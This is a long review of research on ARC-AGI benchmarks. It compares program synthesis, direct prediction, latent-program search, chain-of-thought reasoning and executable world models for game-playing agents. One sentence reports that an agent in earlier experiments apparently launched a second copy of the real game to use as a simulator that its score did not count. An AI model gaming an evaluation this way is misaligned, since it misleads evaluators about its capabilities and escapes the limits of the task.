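The augmentations can easily produce a task that was meant to be new. No training task shifted cells to the left, but reflecting a "shift right" puzzle produces one that does. The direct predictor trained from scratch never solved the "shift left" task without these reflections, and solved it 90 percent of the time with them. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mainly brings out what a model has already learned, and reports no substantial evidence that it enables a model to learn a truly new task.

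That conclusion rests on seven tasks and one fine-tuning system. The program writer also had advantages that the table doesn't show. It trained on the correct program for each task, step by step, in a language of 34 operations that could express all the answers. But it had fewer training pairs, 200,000 against 800,000.

Some of its programs were shorter than the ones Ouellette had written, which he presents as a sign of invention. One program omits the step that clears the leftmost column after a shift, because that column was already empty in the grid the search was given. The program works for that grid but would give a wrong answer if the column were not empty. A search that stops at the first match does not favour the general rule over a shortcut like this.

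*Exactness at Inference* (2026) classifies test-time fine-tuning as approximate however well it scores, because fine-tuning produces weights rather than anything a computer could execute exactly. This distinction should matter most on inputs far outside the training range, where an approximation has no nearby training examples to rely on.

### Rules from observations alone

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of this kind. The test uses a toy simulation of a software project, with numbers for the backlog, the bugs and the "debt" that builds up from shortcuts. Each action changes the numbers by fixed rules. One rule adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs.

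In most of the experiments, a language model read these rules in English and turned them into a program, while the learned baselines had to work them out from data. To remove this advantage, the researchers gave every method the same 1,000 steps from a player who acted at random. Each step recorded the state before, the action and the state after. Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, had to write a program that reproduced these steps. The baselines were a standard neural network with two hidden layers and a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar step it has seen and copies the result. The researchers then tested all three methods on states about as large as those in the data and on states ten times as large.

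| Method | Familiar range | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Program written from the observed steps | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Program written from the rules in English | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within the range of numbers seen in training, the program was hardly better than the neural network. On larger numbers, it was as accurate as before, while both baselines failed completely. An expression such as `bugs + debt // 4` works the same way for a debt of 8 and a debt of 80. Nothing makes a network trained only on small debts continue the pattern exactly, and here an answer that is off by one counts as wrong. In related tests, more data and a stronger network did not fix this. With 10,000 steps, the network got half of the cases in the training range right and none of the larger ones.

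Chollet expects this kind of generalisation from programs, but the comparison equalises only the observations. The language model had read vast amounts of code and arithmetic, while the baselines were trained from scratch. No test isolated the effect of the program by having the same language model predict the next state directly from the same 1,000 steps. In the closest test, the model received the rules in English and predicted each state directly from them. It was right 40 to 50 percent of the time, and this hardly changed with the size of the numbers, so some of the robustness to larger numbers may come from pretraining. Writing the same rules as a program raised accuracy to 100 percent, but this is stronger evidence that programs help apply a known rule than that they help discover one.

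The induced program was also wrong more often than it was right, and more capable models didn't improve on it. A coding model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.33 and a reasoning model with 20 billion scored 0.43. The coding model reproduced about 90 percent of the observed steps, more than the others, but got no closer to the underlying rules. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the data, because a player who acts at random rarely builds up enough debt to show how debt turns into bugs, so 1,000 steps contain little more information than 100.

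They tested this explanation with a list of 108 candidate rules, using five of them in turn as the hidden rule. A learner that picked the action most likely to separate the remaining candidates identified the rule after 11.2 steps on average. A learner that acted at random needed 14.7, and for two of the five rules it never found the answer within its budget.

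## Methods that lie between the two routes

Li and colleagues kept direct prediction and program writing separate so they could compare them. Many other systems combine the two or don't quite fit either description. Test-time training, for example, produces no program, but it does produce a network with weights adjusted for the specific puzzle.

Three questions help to place a method between the two routes: does it create an intermediate object between the examples and the answer, can that object be run on a new input, and does running it on the examples show whether it is right? For a Python program, the answer to all three is yes, although a wrong program can sometimes fit the examples. A language model that writes the answer grid directly creates no such object. Other methods fall between these two.

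| Method | Intermediate object | What runs it | What a check on the examples shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, fixed weights | None | | |
| Test-time training | Adjusted weights | The network | Little, since the weights may have memorised the examples |
| Latent Program Network | A short list of numbers | A decoder network | Whether the numbers and the decoder together reproduce the examples |
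| Written reasoning | Text about one puzzle | The language model that writes it | Only what the model concludes from its own checking |
| Instructions in English | Text meant for any input | A language model | Whether the rule works, unless the model misapplies it |
| Program writing | Code | An interpreter | Whether the program reproduces the examples |

In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) described a similar range in terms of building blocks. At one end, program search combines a few general operations in long chains. At the other, test-time training shallowly recombines a vast number of specialised functions stored in a network's weights. Chollet and colleagues thought some adaptation at test time was necessary, and reported that no direct predictor with fixed weights had scored above 11 percent on ARC-AGI-1. That figure seems too low, because the reduced version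 of Li and colleagues' direct predictor scored 18 percent on the hidden puzzles without test-time training.

### Falling back on direct prediction

The simplest way to combine the two routes is to leave both unchanged. Li and colleagues' combined system tries program induction first, then predicts the output directly if no program fits the examples.

This works because the system can detect when a program search has found nothing, but it can't tell from a direct prediction whether the answer is right. It can therefore choose between the methods by checking programs against the examples, without using another model. The reverse order would fail because the system would never know when to give up on the direct prediction.

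Suppose some program fits the examples on 40 out of 100 puzzles, and its output is right on 36 of them. If the direct predictor solves 15 of the other 60, the combined system solves 51. The direct predictor contributes only those 15, so it would add nothing if it solved only the same puzzles as the program writer. On the four puzzles where the program fits the examples but gives the wrong output, the system ignores the direct prediction even when it is right. A contestant with two attempts could reduce this loss by submitting one answer from each method.

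Chollet and colleagues reported that the best single-route entries in 2024 scored around 40 percent, and that all the top entries combined both routes. This seems too sweeping, since they describe the winning entry, which scored 53.5 percent, as a language model with test-time training.

### Direct predictions that steer a program search

A fallback can replace a failed program but can't repair it. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning*, used direct predictions inside the search. They observed that the two methods can disagree on a single step. In one list task, the direct predictor gave malformed output, while the program writer correctly found a running product. In another, the direct predictor gave the right list, but the program writer divided every number by four instead of three.

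Suppose a hidden program turns the list (5, 2, 9) into (10, 18) by sorting it, doubling each number and dropping the first. A program writer given only the input and the final output may not find the sorting step. Zenkner and colleagues add a guide, a network that predicts the next intermediate list directly. If the guide predicts (2, 5, 9), the program writer only has to find the operation that turns (5, 2, 9) into (2, 5, 9), which is much easier.

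An earlier system, ExeDec, uses such a guide at every step, so one bad prediction can pull the rest of the program off course. Zenkner and colleagues' system, TIIPS, limits the guide's influence:

1. Write a program with no guidance, always aiming for the final output.
2. If that fails, start again and use the guide for the first step only.
3. If that fails, start again with guidance for the first two steps, and so on up to a limit.

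After the guided steps, the program writer can reach the final output in any way. The system always returns a program, which has to give the right output on an example not used in the search.

The three systems in the table use the same program writer with the same weights, and ExeDec and TIIPS share a guide. Each system got the same number of attempts. The scores are averages over five kinds of unfamiliar task, such as those that need longer programs or familiar operations in a new order.

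| Tasks | Program writer alone | ExeDec, guided at every step | TIIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| String transformations | 6.3% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| List processing | 12.0% | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| List processing with conditions and custom functions | 16.8% | 23.3% | 29.8% |

The guide was so reliable on strings that there was nothing to gain from ignoring it, but it was often wrong on lists. When the simpler list tasks reversed the usual order of operations, ExeDec scored 14.3 percent, the program writer alone scored 16.6 percent, and TIIPS scored 26.6 percent.

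TIIPS also solved tasks that a fallback could not have solved, because a fallback only chooses between finished answers and can't solve a task that both of its components fail. On the simpler list tasks, TIIPS solved about 221 that both other systems missed, or 8 percent of all the tasks that any of the three systems solved. The other two solved only about one that TIIPS missed. On the harder list tasks, TIIPS solved 137 that both others missed, and they solved 46 that TIIPS missed.

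TIIPS still applies guidance rigidly. It always starts with the first step, so if the program writer gets stuck at step four, TIIPS can help there only by guiding steps one to three as well. Zenkner and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't detect when the program writer is stuck and suggest that a learned policy could decide when to use the guide.

### Searching a continuous space of rules

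The Latent Program Network (LPN) takes a different approach and replaces the program with a list of numbers. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, wanted a search like that of program synthesis without a programming language. Bonnet works at Ndea, Chollet and Knoop's laboratory. LPN has three parts:

1. The **encoder** reads each example pair separately and proposes a code z for the rule behind it. The average of these codes is the first guess.
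2. The **search** adjusts the code so that it explains the examples better.
3. The **decoder** takes the final code and the new input, and predicts the output cell by cell.

Each search step moves the code in the direction that most increases the decoder's probability of the correct example outputs:

z ← z + α · ∇_z Σ_i log p_θ(y_i | x_i, z)

Here α is the step size, and the sum runs over the example pairs. The network's weights, θ, stay fixed. In the ARC version the network has 178 million weights, but the search changes only the 256 numbers of the code.

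During training, LPN predicts each output from a code based on the other pairs. If the encoder also received the pair being predicted, it could pass the answer grid to the decoder instead of a rule. A second term in the training loss keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information each can carry.

Macfarlane and Bonnet first tested LPN on a simple task. Each input is a black 10 by 10 grid with one blue cell, which marks where to paste a 4 by 4 pattern shown in the examples. A small network trained with one search step reached 8.6 percent accuracy without search at test time and 99.5 percent after 100 steps of following the gradient. Trying 250 random codes instead gave only 10.2 percent. On patterns unlike those in training, search raised LPN's accuracy from 0 to 88 percent, while ordinary test-time training never exceeded 2 percent.

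The gains were smaller on ARC-AGI-1. The researchers trained LPN on newly generated examples of the 400 training puzzles. On the evaluation puzzles, whose rules can be quite different, search doubled the score from 7.75 to 15.5 percent. Nearly all of this gain came with the first hundredfold increase in computation, and another hundredfold increase added a quarter of a point. Test-time training started lower, at 5.85 percent, and peaked at 16 percent.

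The plateau probably occurs because the search can only find rules that the decoder has learned to carry out. Macfarlane and Bonnet blame the narrow range of rules in training. Deliège and colleagues' experiments with VARC, whose task embedding plays much the same role as LPN's code, show how this limit can arise. The version that had learned to move a cell could not combine horizontal and vertical moves into a diagonal one unless its training had included some diagonal moves. The researchers also could not produce a move of four cells from the embeddings for moves of three cells and one cell, even by applying two embeddings in turn. On ARC itself, however, applying two embeddings in turn raised the first-attempt score from 14.8 to 17.3 percent.

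A network can therefore run and check a code in LPN, but the code may lack the property Chollet values most in programs, which is that known parts can be combined into something new.

### o3 and programs in natural language

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the question of whether written reasoning could have that property. o3 is a language model that writes out long step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Chollet's report for ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gave its scores on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A preview version scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle, at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560 per puzzle. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent when it answered directly. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released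 in April 2025 was a different model.

In Chollet's view, GPT-4o failed because it could only retrieve stored programs, not combine them into a new one. He proposed that o3 could combine them through "natural language program search and execution within token space". o3 would search through possible chains of thought, each describing the steps to a solution, and a second model would probably evaluate which were promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that plays board games by searching a tree of moves.

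He also said that o3 differed in two ways from the hybrid he had been recommending. First, no interpreter runs its "programs", so o3 can't test them against reality and must rely on a model to evaluate them, which may fail on unfamiliar tasks. Second, he thought o3 could not learn to write such programs by itself and needed chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled.

Chollet acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* collected simpler accounts from people closer to this kind of model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o3's predecessor, o1, as "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning), and o3 as the result of more such training. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI suggested that each might be a single language model writing a single text, which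 would mean that neither used a separate judge or tree search.

According to ARC Prize's figures, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so it used the extra computation in the expensive setting to make more attempts rather than longer ones. This fits repeated sampling from one model at least as well as it fits an elaborate tree search.

His second point has also held up poorly. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, another reasoning model, by rewarding correct final answers and ignoring the content of the reasoning. A model can therefore learn to write useful chains of thought without human experts labelling the steps.

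### Does the text work like a program?

A model can search within a single text by proposing a rule, finding that it fails and trying another, so Chollet's reading doesn't depend on a tree search. ARC Prize (2025) quotes this kind of self-correction from several models. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and tries other arrangements.

Written steps can also store intermediate results, as variables do in a program. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to multiply. When it had to give the product immediately, it began to struggle with pairs of three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. When it wrote out the steps, it was nearly always right. This is good evidence that the written steps carry out part of the computation. However, the model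 had already practised the procedure for multiplication, whereas it would have to find the procedure for an ARC puzzle itself.

The text a model writes before its answer can improve the answer without describing how the model reached it. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before each path, the models wrote a log in the style of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. A* follows exact rules, so the researchers could check every line of the log.

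The models did much better with logs than without, but they often found a correct path after an invalid log. The researchers also trained models on mazes paired with logs from different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on correct logs, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate but did not make the logs more valid. If the log were a program that produced the path, replacing it with one for another maze should have made the path wrong.

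This shows that a model's success after writing out its reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning caused the success, though the text may still matter in large models. Half a billion parameters may be enough to find a path internally, with the extra tokens providing only more room for computation. *Position* (2025), an essay against describing these texts as thinking, points out that rewarding correct final answers doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct.

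The length of the text is another reason for doubt. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved it with 138,000. ARC Prize interprets longer reasoning as a longer program, but most of the 138,000 tokens must have recorded exploration or checking. At best, the text contains a program along with a record of the search for it.

### One rule, many inputs

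If `max(x)` is the correct program for a task, it gives the right answer for every list, so a good test of whether a model has found something like a program is to give it more inputs for the same rule.

Deliège and colleagues' results on ConceptARC allow a rough version of this test, because each task has three test inputs. With two attempts per input, their best version of VARC solved 57.1 percent of the inputs, but it solved all three inputs on only 37.5 percent of the tasks. If each task's rule were either entirely right or wrong, the two figures would be equal. If errors were independent, only 18.6 percent of tasks would be fully solved. The actual 37.5 percent lies between these two cases, and inputs from the same task probably succeed or fail together partly because some tasks are easier than others.

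In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state a rule in English along with each ConceptARC answer. In over 90 percent of the cases they examined, the answer grid followed the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. However, a model could have written the rule to fit an answer it had reached in some other way.

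They also found that models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it. When o3 saw the puzzles as images and could run Python, it stated the intended rule on 40.0 percent of tasks but produced the right grid on only 29.2 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 percent. An interpreter running the rule as a program would not make this error, provided it received the grid correctly.

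Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested reuse more thoroughly. After seeing the examples of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

- write a Python program for it, which the researchers ran on some 300 further examples
- judge which of five new pairs follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- find an input that would produce a given output

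Three leading models, including GPT-5.4, produced the correct grid on 84 to 89 percent of the 400 training puzzles. The five models in the study passed all five tests on 21 to 58 percent of those puzzles, and on 1 to 8 percent of 50 new ones. How often a model produced the correct grid was a poor guide to how often it passed all five tests. Kimi K2.5 produced the correct grid on 63.4 percent of puzzles, against 72.9 percent for MiniMax M2.5, but passed all five tests nearly twice as often.

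Passing five tests is harder than passing one, so some drop was inevitable. A follow-up with GPT-5.4 gives clearer evidence. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which it had passed every test and repeated the tests ten times with new material. It failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles. But the programs it had written gave the same verdict however many new inputs the researchers tried, up to 10,000. GPT-5.4 was less dependable when it had to use the rule without the code, though it was still usually right. On average it passed the whole set of tests 70 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 91 percent on each of the four tests that varied, if errors were independent.

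Beger and colleagues put more weight on another result. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test, the program's output matched the mistaken answer only 21.1 percent of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a fully correct program could never produce a mistaken answer, so a low rate was almost certain. The 21.1 percent presumably comes from programs that passed the puzzle's own examples but were wrong elsewhere. The informative finding is that models make mistakes on other tests even after writing a correct program.

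Each test also began in a new conversation with only the original examples, so the model had to work out the rule again every time and may have reached a different one. *PotARCin* shows that models don't reliably find and use the same rule twice, but it doesn't show whether a particular chain of thought contains a reusable rule.

Writing code doesn't settle how far a rule extends, either. In one puzzle, each row of a 3 by 3 grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. One set of test inputs extends this to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. The original examples give no reason to write a program that divides rows this way. On a broad set of inputs with extensions like this, the accuracy of the models' programs fell to about 3 percent.

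### Could anything count against the thesis?

Chollet's claim that strong generalisation needs programs is hard to test because he uses the word "program" so broadly. Counting fitted weights as programs already leaves the claim with little content, and in their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues count chains of thought as programs too. If all of these count, no result could contradict the claim.

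Chollet's account of o3 shows the problem. He interpreted an apparent counterexample as a case of program search. Some of the details he added could be wrong, such as the second model that judges the chains of thought. His broad claim would still hold without them, because a single text with a few false starts also counts as a search.

One proposed test is to measure how scores rise with computation. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), a paper about representing the programming language Lisp in vectors, argues that if guided search is not much better than further training, performance should improve only with the logarithm of the time spent searching. o3's results look much like this. It gained 11.8 points from 172 times as much computation, or about five points for each tenfold increase, but two settings are too few to establish a curve. Greenblatt's system, which undoubtedly searched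 for programs, also improved logarithmically, so the test can show that a search is inefficient but not whether it is a search for programs.

A narrower definition would make the thesis testable. Suppose a program must be something one can separate from the puzzle and apply to new inputs, its parts must be able to be recombined, and changing it must change the answers accordingly. Python code meets this definition. Berman's English instructions largely meet it too, since a language model applied the same instructions to every grid, though it sometimes made mistakes. LPN's codes can be separated from the puzzle and applied to new inputs, but it is doubtful that they can be recombined freely.

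To test whether a chain of thought contains a program, one could take the text a model wrote while solving a new puzzle, remove the examples and the answer, and give the rest to a fresh copy of the model with ten new inputs. If the text contains a program, the copy should solve most of them, and changing "largest" to "smallest" in the text should change the outputs to match. If models kept solving unfamiliar puzzles while their texts failed both tests, Chollet could no longer explain their success by programs in natural language. He could still say that the program was somewhere in the network's internal activity, but he would then have to say how to find it and what evidence would show that it was missing.

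## Learning the rules of an unknown environment

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come with examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 an agent has to produce its own by playing an unfamiliar game and watching what happens. Each move gives it an input-output pair, in which the input is the current screen and the chosen action, and the output is the next screen. As in the earlier puzzles, the agent can use transduction, picking its next move directly from what it has seen, or program induction, first writing a program that reproduces these pairs and then using it to choose moves. But each example now takes a move, and an agent that understands the game poorly will also tend to collect uninformative examples, like the random player in Schwoebel and colleagues' simulation.

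### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a benchmark for which the ARC Prize Foundation built 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win, and so has to work out both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

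The designers used program length to keep the games distinct. If one program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the number of actions taken by a player near the middle of the ranking became the human baseline, h. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores:

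level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that uses 20 actions scores 25 percent, and one that uses 100 scores 1 percent. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29 percent. If it had taken twice as many actions on those levels, it would score about 7 percent.

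Only moves in the game count towards an agent's score. Like Chollet's 2019 formula, the score doesn't include computation, so the agent can reason or run code between moves without affecting it. This makes an accurate simulation of the game very valuable, because the agent can try thousands of plans in it without making a move in the game.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are hidden, harder, and deliberately different from the public ones. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. By November GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

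### Choosing moves or modelling the game

ARC Prize announced the first three prizewinners in the 2026 contest after a June deadline, and their entries illustrate both approaches. The second- and third-place entries showed a language model pictures of the board and asked it for its next action. The winner, Tufa Labs' "The Duck", turned the board into Python variables and let a language model write and run code between moves. Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and that it did better improvising its own code. The entries used different language models, so their ranking doesn't show which approach is better.

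An agent can go further and write an executable world model, a program that predicts how its environment responds to actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, set out the procedure in full. At each step t, the program P takes the current screen o, the chosen action a, and a record z of anything the screen doesn't show. It returns a prediction of the next screen, along with an updated record:

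(predicted o_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)

The agent works in a loop:

1. It writes or revises the program, which has to pick out the objects on the screen and specify what each action does to them.
2. It replays its whole history through the program and lists every move where the prediction differs from what happened.
3. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a target. The target can be a win, a point along the way, or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
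4. It carries out the plan one move at a time, comparing each prediction with the real result. At the first mismatch, it abandons the plan and returns to step 1.

In one game, the program predicted that an orange symbol would stay orange when the player carried it over a certain spot, but the symbol turned blue. The mismatch revealed a rule the program had left out.

Searching inside the program can save many moves. Suppose a room has 100 positions and the player can move in four directions. There are about 17 million sequences of 12 moves, but a search that visits each position only once can find the shortest route with at most 400 predictions, none of which counts as an action.

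Two systems from 2024 had already used programs in this way. WorldCoder, by Tang and colleagues, wrote a Python model of its environment, revised the model whenever an observation contradicted it, and planned with it. Code World Models, by Dainese and colleagues, had a language model write and repair such programs, and used tree search to choose which versions to develop. Zeng and colleagues point out that systems like these followed a learning procedure fixed by their designers and typically received the state of the environment ready-made. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 starts with 4,096 coloured cells and has to decide what counts as an object. In Schema, the agent also decides when to experiment, revise the program or plan.

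Zeng and colleagues tested what each part contributed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No comparison after each move | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points, and removing the comparison after each move lowered it by more. Without it, the agent often continued with a plan after a prediction had failed, and such moves made up 58 percent of its actions. In one level, its program wrongly treated refuelling stations as reusable. The agent took 42 more actions after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Following a wrong program without checking it may be worse than having no program,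 but with only ten games, a single bad run could account for the six-point gap between the two versions.

Knowing the rules was also not enough for efficient play. In another level, the version without search had a program that reproduced all 252 recorded moves, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version.

### Rodionov's four agents

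Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, had combined several of these mechanisms in an earlier agent, which he described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). Its results couldn't show which mechanisms mattered. In July 2026, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent, each of which added something to the one before:

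- **Text.** The agent keeps a short written description of the game's rules.
- **Program.** The agent also maintains a program that models the game, with code for planning, and organises both as it likes.
- **Simplification.** Between rounds of play, the agent also receives prompts to simplify its program, for instance by replacing special cases with shared rules.
- **Replay checks.** The program must also follow a fixed layout and draw the game's screen. The agent receives tools that rerun every recorded attempt and require all 4,096 cells to match after each move.

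All four versions ran on OpenAI's coding agent Codex and could use files and run Python. Rodionov tested each with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at high and extra-high reasoning effort, and had it play each of the 25 public games once. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, how many of the 183 levels were left unsolved.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
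| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% (85) | 33.5% (92) | 30.6% (88) | 39.2% (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% (71) | 44.7% (73) | 53.1% (59) | 53.7% (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% (36) | 51.2% (53) | 58.4% (34) | 65.6% (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% (17) | 69.7% (17) | 73.1% (14) | 74.8% (12) |

The version with replay checks ranked first in every setting. Requiring a program but no checks had mixed results, and with GPT-5.5 it scored lower than text at both effort levels. Rodionov suggests that building a simulator diverted effort from playing the game. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may have been simplifying a program that wasn't yet correct.

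Model and effort affected the score more than version did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34.4 percent in the weakest setting to 72.5 percent in the strongest. Replay checks used between 1.8 and 3.3 times as many tokens as text, weighted by price. More reasoning raised the score more cheaply than a verified program did. With GPT-5.5, text at extra-high effort scored seven points higher than replay checks at high effort and used a third as many weighted tokens.

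Since each version played each game only once per setting, luck could explain some of the differences. In the strongest setting, the version with replay checks scored 4.8 percent on one game, but between 48 and 100 percent on the same game in the other three settings. A swing of 95 points on one game changes the average by 3.8 points, which is more than the gap between text and replay checks in that setting. Still, if all four versions were equally good, the one with replay checks would have only a 1 in 256 chance of ranking first in all four settings. Its advantage is probably real but small, and it can't be credited to the checks alone, because this version also introduced the fixed layout and ready-made templates.

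Rodionov then ran updated text and replay-check versions with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the replay-check version scored 99.0 percent and completed all 183 levels, while the text version scored 92.3 percent and left five unsolved. At maximum effort, both completed every level. The text version scored 96.0 percent and the replay-check version 98.8 percent, but the text version used less than a third as many weighted tokens.

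At maximum effort, the versions therefore differed mainly in efficiency. The text version took 10,111 actions in total and the version with replay checks took 7,758, while the human baselines add up to 17,135. Zeng and colleagues found that the gap also narrowed on DiG-bench, a set of text-based games with hidden rules. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic setup. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic setup.

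GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so its training data may have included them. Rodionov's setup hid the names of the games and the benchmark, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens. He added these precautions partly because an agent in earlier experiments appeared to have started a second copy of the real game to use as a simulator that didn't count towards its score.

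The text agents could also write code, including small simulators that they didn't have to maintain. Rodionov's experiment therefore tests whether requiring agents to maintain a program helps, not whether they can do without programs.

This may help explain an apparent conflict with Schema's results. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort in plain Codex, where it could keep notes and run code, and it scored 62.3 percent on the public games, compared with 96.7 percent in Schema. But Rodionov's text version, also built on Codex, scored 96.0 percent with the same model and effort, without requiring the agent to write a world model. Rodionov prompted the agent to maintain a description of the rules, analyse each failure and, when it was stuck, look for overlooked evidence. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of Schema's lead over plain Codex might have come from practices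 like these, which don't require a lasting program.

### Three kinds of error

Errors are easier to see in weaker models. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of games and reasoning from the two models, which had both scored below 0.5% on the semi-private games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. The analysis identified three main kinds of error.

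The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out how it fit into the game as a whole. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and two steps later that another key poured or dipped paint. It never combined these facts into the plan the level required, which was to turn the container the right way and then dip it to reproduce a target picture.

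In other cases, the models mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves testing rules that didn't apply.

The models could also complete a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. But the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

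An executable world model would help with some of these errors more than others. A program for Breakout would fail its replay within a few moves. The teleporting theory resembles a false positive. An exact replay might have exposed it on the first level, and if not, a failed prediction on the second level probably would have. But a program could have the right rules for the rotating container and the paint, pass every replay, and still be useless to an agent that hadn't guessed the goal. Once the agent had a goal, a search could find the right combination of moves.

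ARC Prize also found that when the models failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a simple but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider many theories, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the evidence about it comes from separate runs in which it was prompted to explain itself more fully.

### What the model could remember

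Some of these failures may have been failures of memory. OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems in the official test setup. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past actions and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

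At one character per cell, a screen takes 4,096 characters, so the model's input could hold at most about 42 screens at a time. The human baselines for the public games average about 94 actions per level. The start of a level could therefore drop out of the input well before the model finished the level.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published no score for either setting alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from retained reasoning. According to The Decoder, Chollet said that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if the settings and the cost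 are clearly reported.

OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings, so it had an interest in the result. But ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. In the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. When the setup preserved Astra's reasoning and used compaction, the scores were 98.4 and 98.6 percent.

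Astra needed little extra effort to play well when its reasoning was preserved. Effort made a large difference when the reasoning was not preserved, presumably because the model had to work out much of the game again before each move. Preserving the reasoning also reduced the cost of the test at medium effort from about $48,000 to $19,000.

Neither setup required Astra to write a program, but ARC Prize observed that the model represented the games as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track the state and plan its moves. ARC Prize likened this notation to a domain-specific language. The rules are closer to Berman's English instructions than to Python code, because a language model has to apply them. Code may also have played a part, since a company's model may use tools behind its interface that ARC Prize can't see.

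### Searching a complete history

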